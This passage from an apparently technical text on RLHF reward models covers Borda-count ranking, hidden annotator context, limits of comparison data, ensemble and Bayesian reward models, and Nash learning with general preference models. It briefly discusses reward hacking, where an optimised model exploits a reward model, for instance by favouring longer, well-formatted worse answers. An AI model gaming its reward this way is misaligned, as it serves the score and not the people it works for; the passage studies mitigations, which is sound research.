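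However, an ordering does not necessarily represent a set of values. Describing one model's choices about which isotope has the longer half-life took the equivalent of more than four orderings, even though that question has a right answer.

### What a score measures when annotators differ

A reward model trained on inconsistent preferences still produces a ranking. Dong and colleagues cite Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024), who showed that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the share of comparisons a response wins, averaged over its rivals.

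In an example from Xing, responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, yet the fitted scores put B above A because B has the higher Borda count, winning 64% of its comparisons on average while A wins 60%. If the developers had left C out of the comparisons, A would have come first. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses annotators saw.

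Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as who the annotator is. They showed that averaging over it can give very different results from averaging people's utilities. Suppose 60% of annotators find one answer slightly better than another, and 40% find it seriously harmful. If they always choose the answer they prefer, that answer wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score, because a choice doesn't record how strongly anyone feels.

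Adding the annotator's group as an input would let the reward model predict each group's choices. But the developer would then have to decide how to weigh the groups.

Xing's main argument concerns differences that annotators don't notice. A comparison can split 50-50 because two answers are equally good or because the difference is hard to see. Xing proves that comparison data alone can't separate true value from attention and built-in biases, since for any set of true values, some combination of biases explains the data perfectly. A Bayesian prior, a larger reward model or more labels of the same kind can't resolve this on their own.

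Even when annotators notice a little, learning takes many labels. The number needed to tell which answer is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels. For the confident wrong answers in the four-type example, a fact check is likely to help more than another 100,000 quick comparisons.

### Ensembles and Bayesian reward models

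An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained separately, usually with different random starting points or different data. Developers can average their scores and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

A *Bayesian* reward model instead represents some of its internal quantities as probability distributions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) models the reward as a weighted sum of non-negative internal factors. The prior pushes most factors and weights towards zero, which discourages the model from relying on incidental features.

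The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a 2-billion-parameter reward model scored the better response higher. Only the first of the four tests used data from the same source as the training data.

| Reward model | Training comparisons | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Ensemble | 40,000 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
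| Bayesian | 40,000 | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 72.5 |
| Single | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.2 |

The ensemble improved accuracy by at most two points. The Bayesian model did better than a standard model trained on ten times as much data, but its advantage shrank with stronger starting points. With a newer 2-billion-parameter model and 40,000 comparisons, it gained 3 to 4 points. When Duan and colleagues used it to refine a leading 8-billion-parameter reward model, RewardBench accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.6%.

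They also measured the correlation between length and score on pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. It was 0.488 for the standard model and 0.123 for the Bayesian one. This looks like a real reduction in insufficiency. The output is still a single number, but it depends less on length and so can reflect more of something else. The standard model must have made poor use of information already in the annotators' choices, since by Xing's argument no prior could have supplied a distinction that the annotators missed.

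Averaging an ensemble can similarly remove some random error, but its main attraction is that disagreement among its models gives a measure of uncertainty. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) tested how well this disagreement predicts mistakes. They trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts and compared the models' average prediction with labels from a language model on 37,614 new pairs. Accuracy was 92.0% on the tenth of pairs with the least disagreement and 59.4% on the tenth with the most.

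Disagreement is a useful but far from complete signal of mistakes. A randomly chosen mistake had higher disagreement than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The tenth of pairs with the most disagreement contained only about a sixth of the mistakes. A simpler signal, how close the average prediction was to 50%, did slightly better on the first comparison, at 71%.

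The reward models in an ensemble disagree when the data leave room for different predictions, but not when they all learn the same mistake. If annotators consistently rate confident wrong answers as highly as right ones, five reward models trained on their choices will all give both the same score. Disagreement therefore reflects uncertainty due to limited data, but it can be zero even when the labels leave out a distinction.

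Developers can still use disagreement to decide where to collect better labels. Formenti and colleagues trained two language models to write pairs of responses on which the ensemble would disagree. After this training, 9.6% of the pairs were both high in disagreement and confirmed mistakes, up from 4.4% before. Careful labels on such pairs might reduce insufficiency, but the researchers didn't retrain the preference models.

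### Predicting distributions or preferences directly

A *distributional* reward model predicts how ratings will be spread, not just their average. It would separate the response that everyone rates 6 from the one that splits judges between 10 and 0. Jiang and colleagues do something close to this when they add the means of further functions of θ. The two distributional models mentioned earlier under calibration were more accurate than their baseline at identifying the better response, but that doesn't show whether the spread they predict is right.

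A developer still has to turn the distribution into a probability of accepting the response. The two responses tie again if the developer uses the average, but not if the developer uses the share of judges who give at least 5, which is 100% for the first response and 60% for the second. So a distributional model reduces insufficiency only if the acceptance rule uses more than the mean, and choosing which features of the distribution to use means choosing a target. The spread is also ambiguous unless the model separates disagreement among people from uncertainty due to its own lack of data.

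*General preference models* take two responses and predict the probability that people prefer the first. Because they don't score each response separately, they can represent cycles. One way to use them is *Nash learning*, in which two language models are each trained to produce responses that people would prefer to the other's. In the three-response cycle, the solution is to give each response a third of the time.

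Liu and colleagues prove that, without a penalty for diverging from the reference model, Nash learning converges to a single response if and only if a majority prefers that response to every other one. In their random-ranking model, such a winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows, so the output usually stays varied. They consider this an advantage over reward-based training, which tends to collapse to one response when the reward is fully optimized.

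However, Nash learning changes the target, so representing every preference correctly doesn't make the output match the intended distribution. In the four-type example, suppose annotators can tell all four types apart. A majority then prefers A to everything else, so the solution is to produce only As. The good rate would be 90%, higher than the intended distribution's 77.3%, but the output would be 0.449 from that distribution in total variation, further than the unselected reference model is.

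General preference models may also be easier to exploit, because an optimiser may find responses that they overrate by more. Formenti and colleagues consider a case where a score does explain people's preferences, with K responses and n annotations for every pair. A reward model can combine all the comparisons that involve a response, while a general model that learns each pair separately has only n annotations for each. Their upper bound on the general model's largest error is greater by a factor of order √K. With 100 responses and 100 annotations per pair, the bounds at 95% confidence are about 0.25 for the general model and 0.04 for the reward model.

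This compares upper bounds in a toy problem, not measurements. A neural network generalises from one pair to similar ones, so the real gap is probably smaller. The example also assumes no cycles. In the three-response cycle, a reward model predicts 50% where the truth is 67%, and no amount of data reduces that error, while the general model's error shrinks with more annotations.
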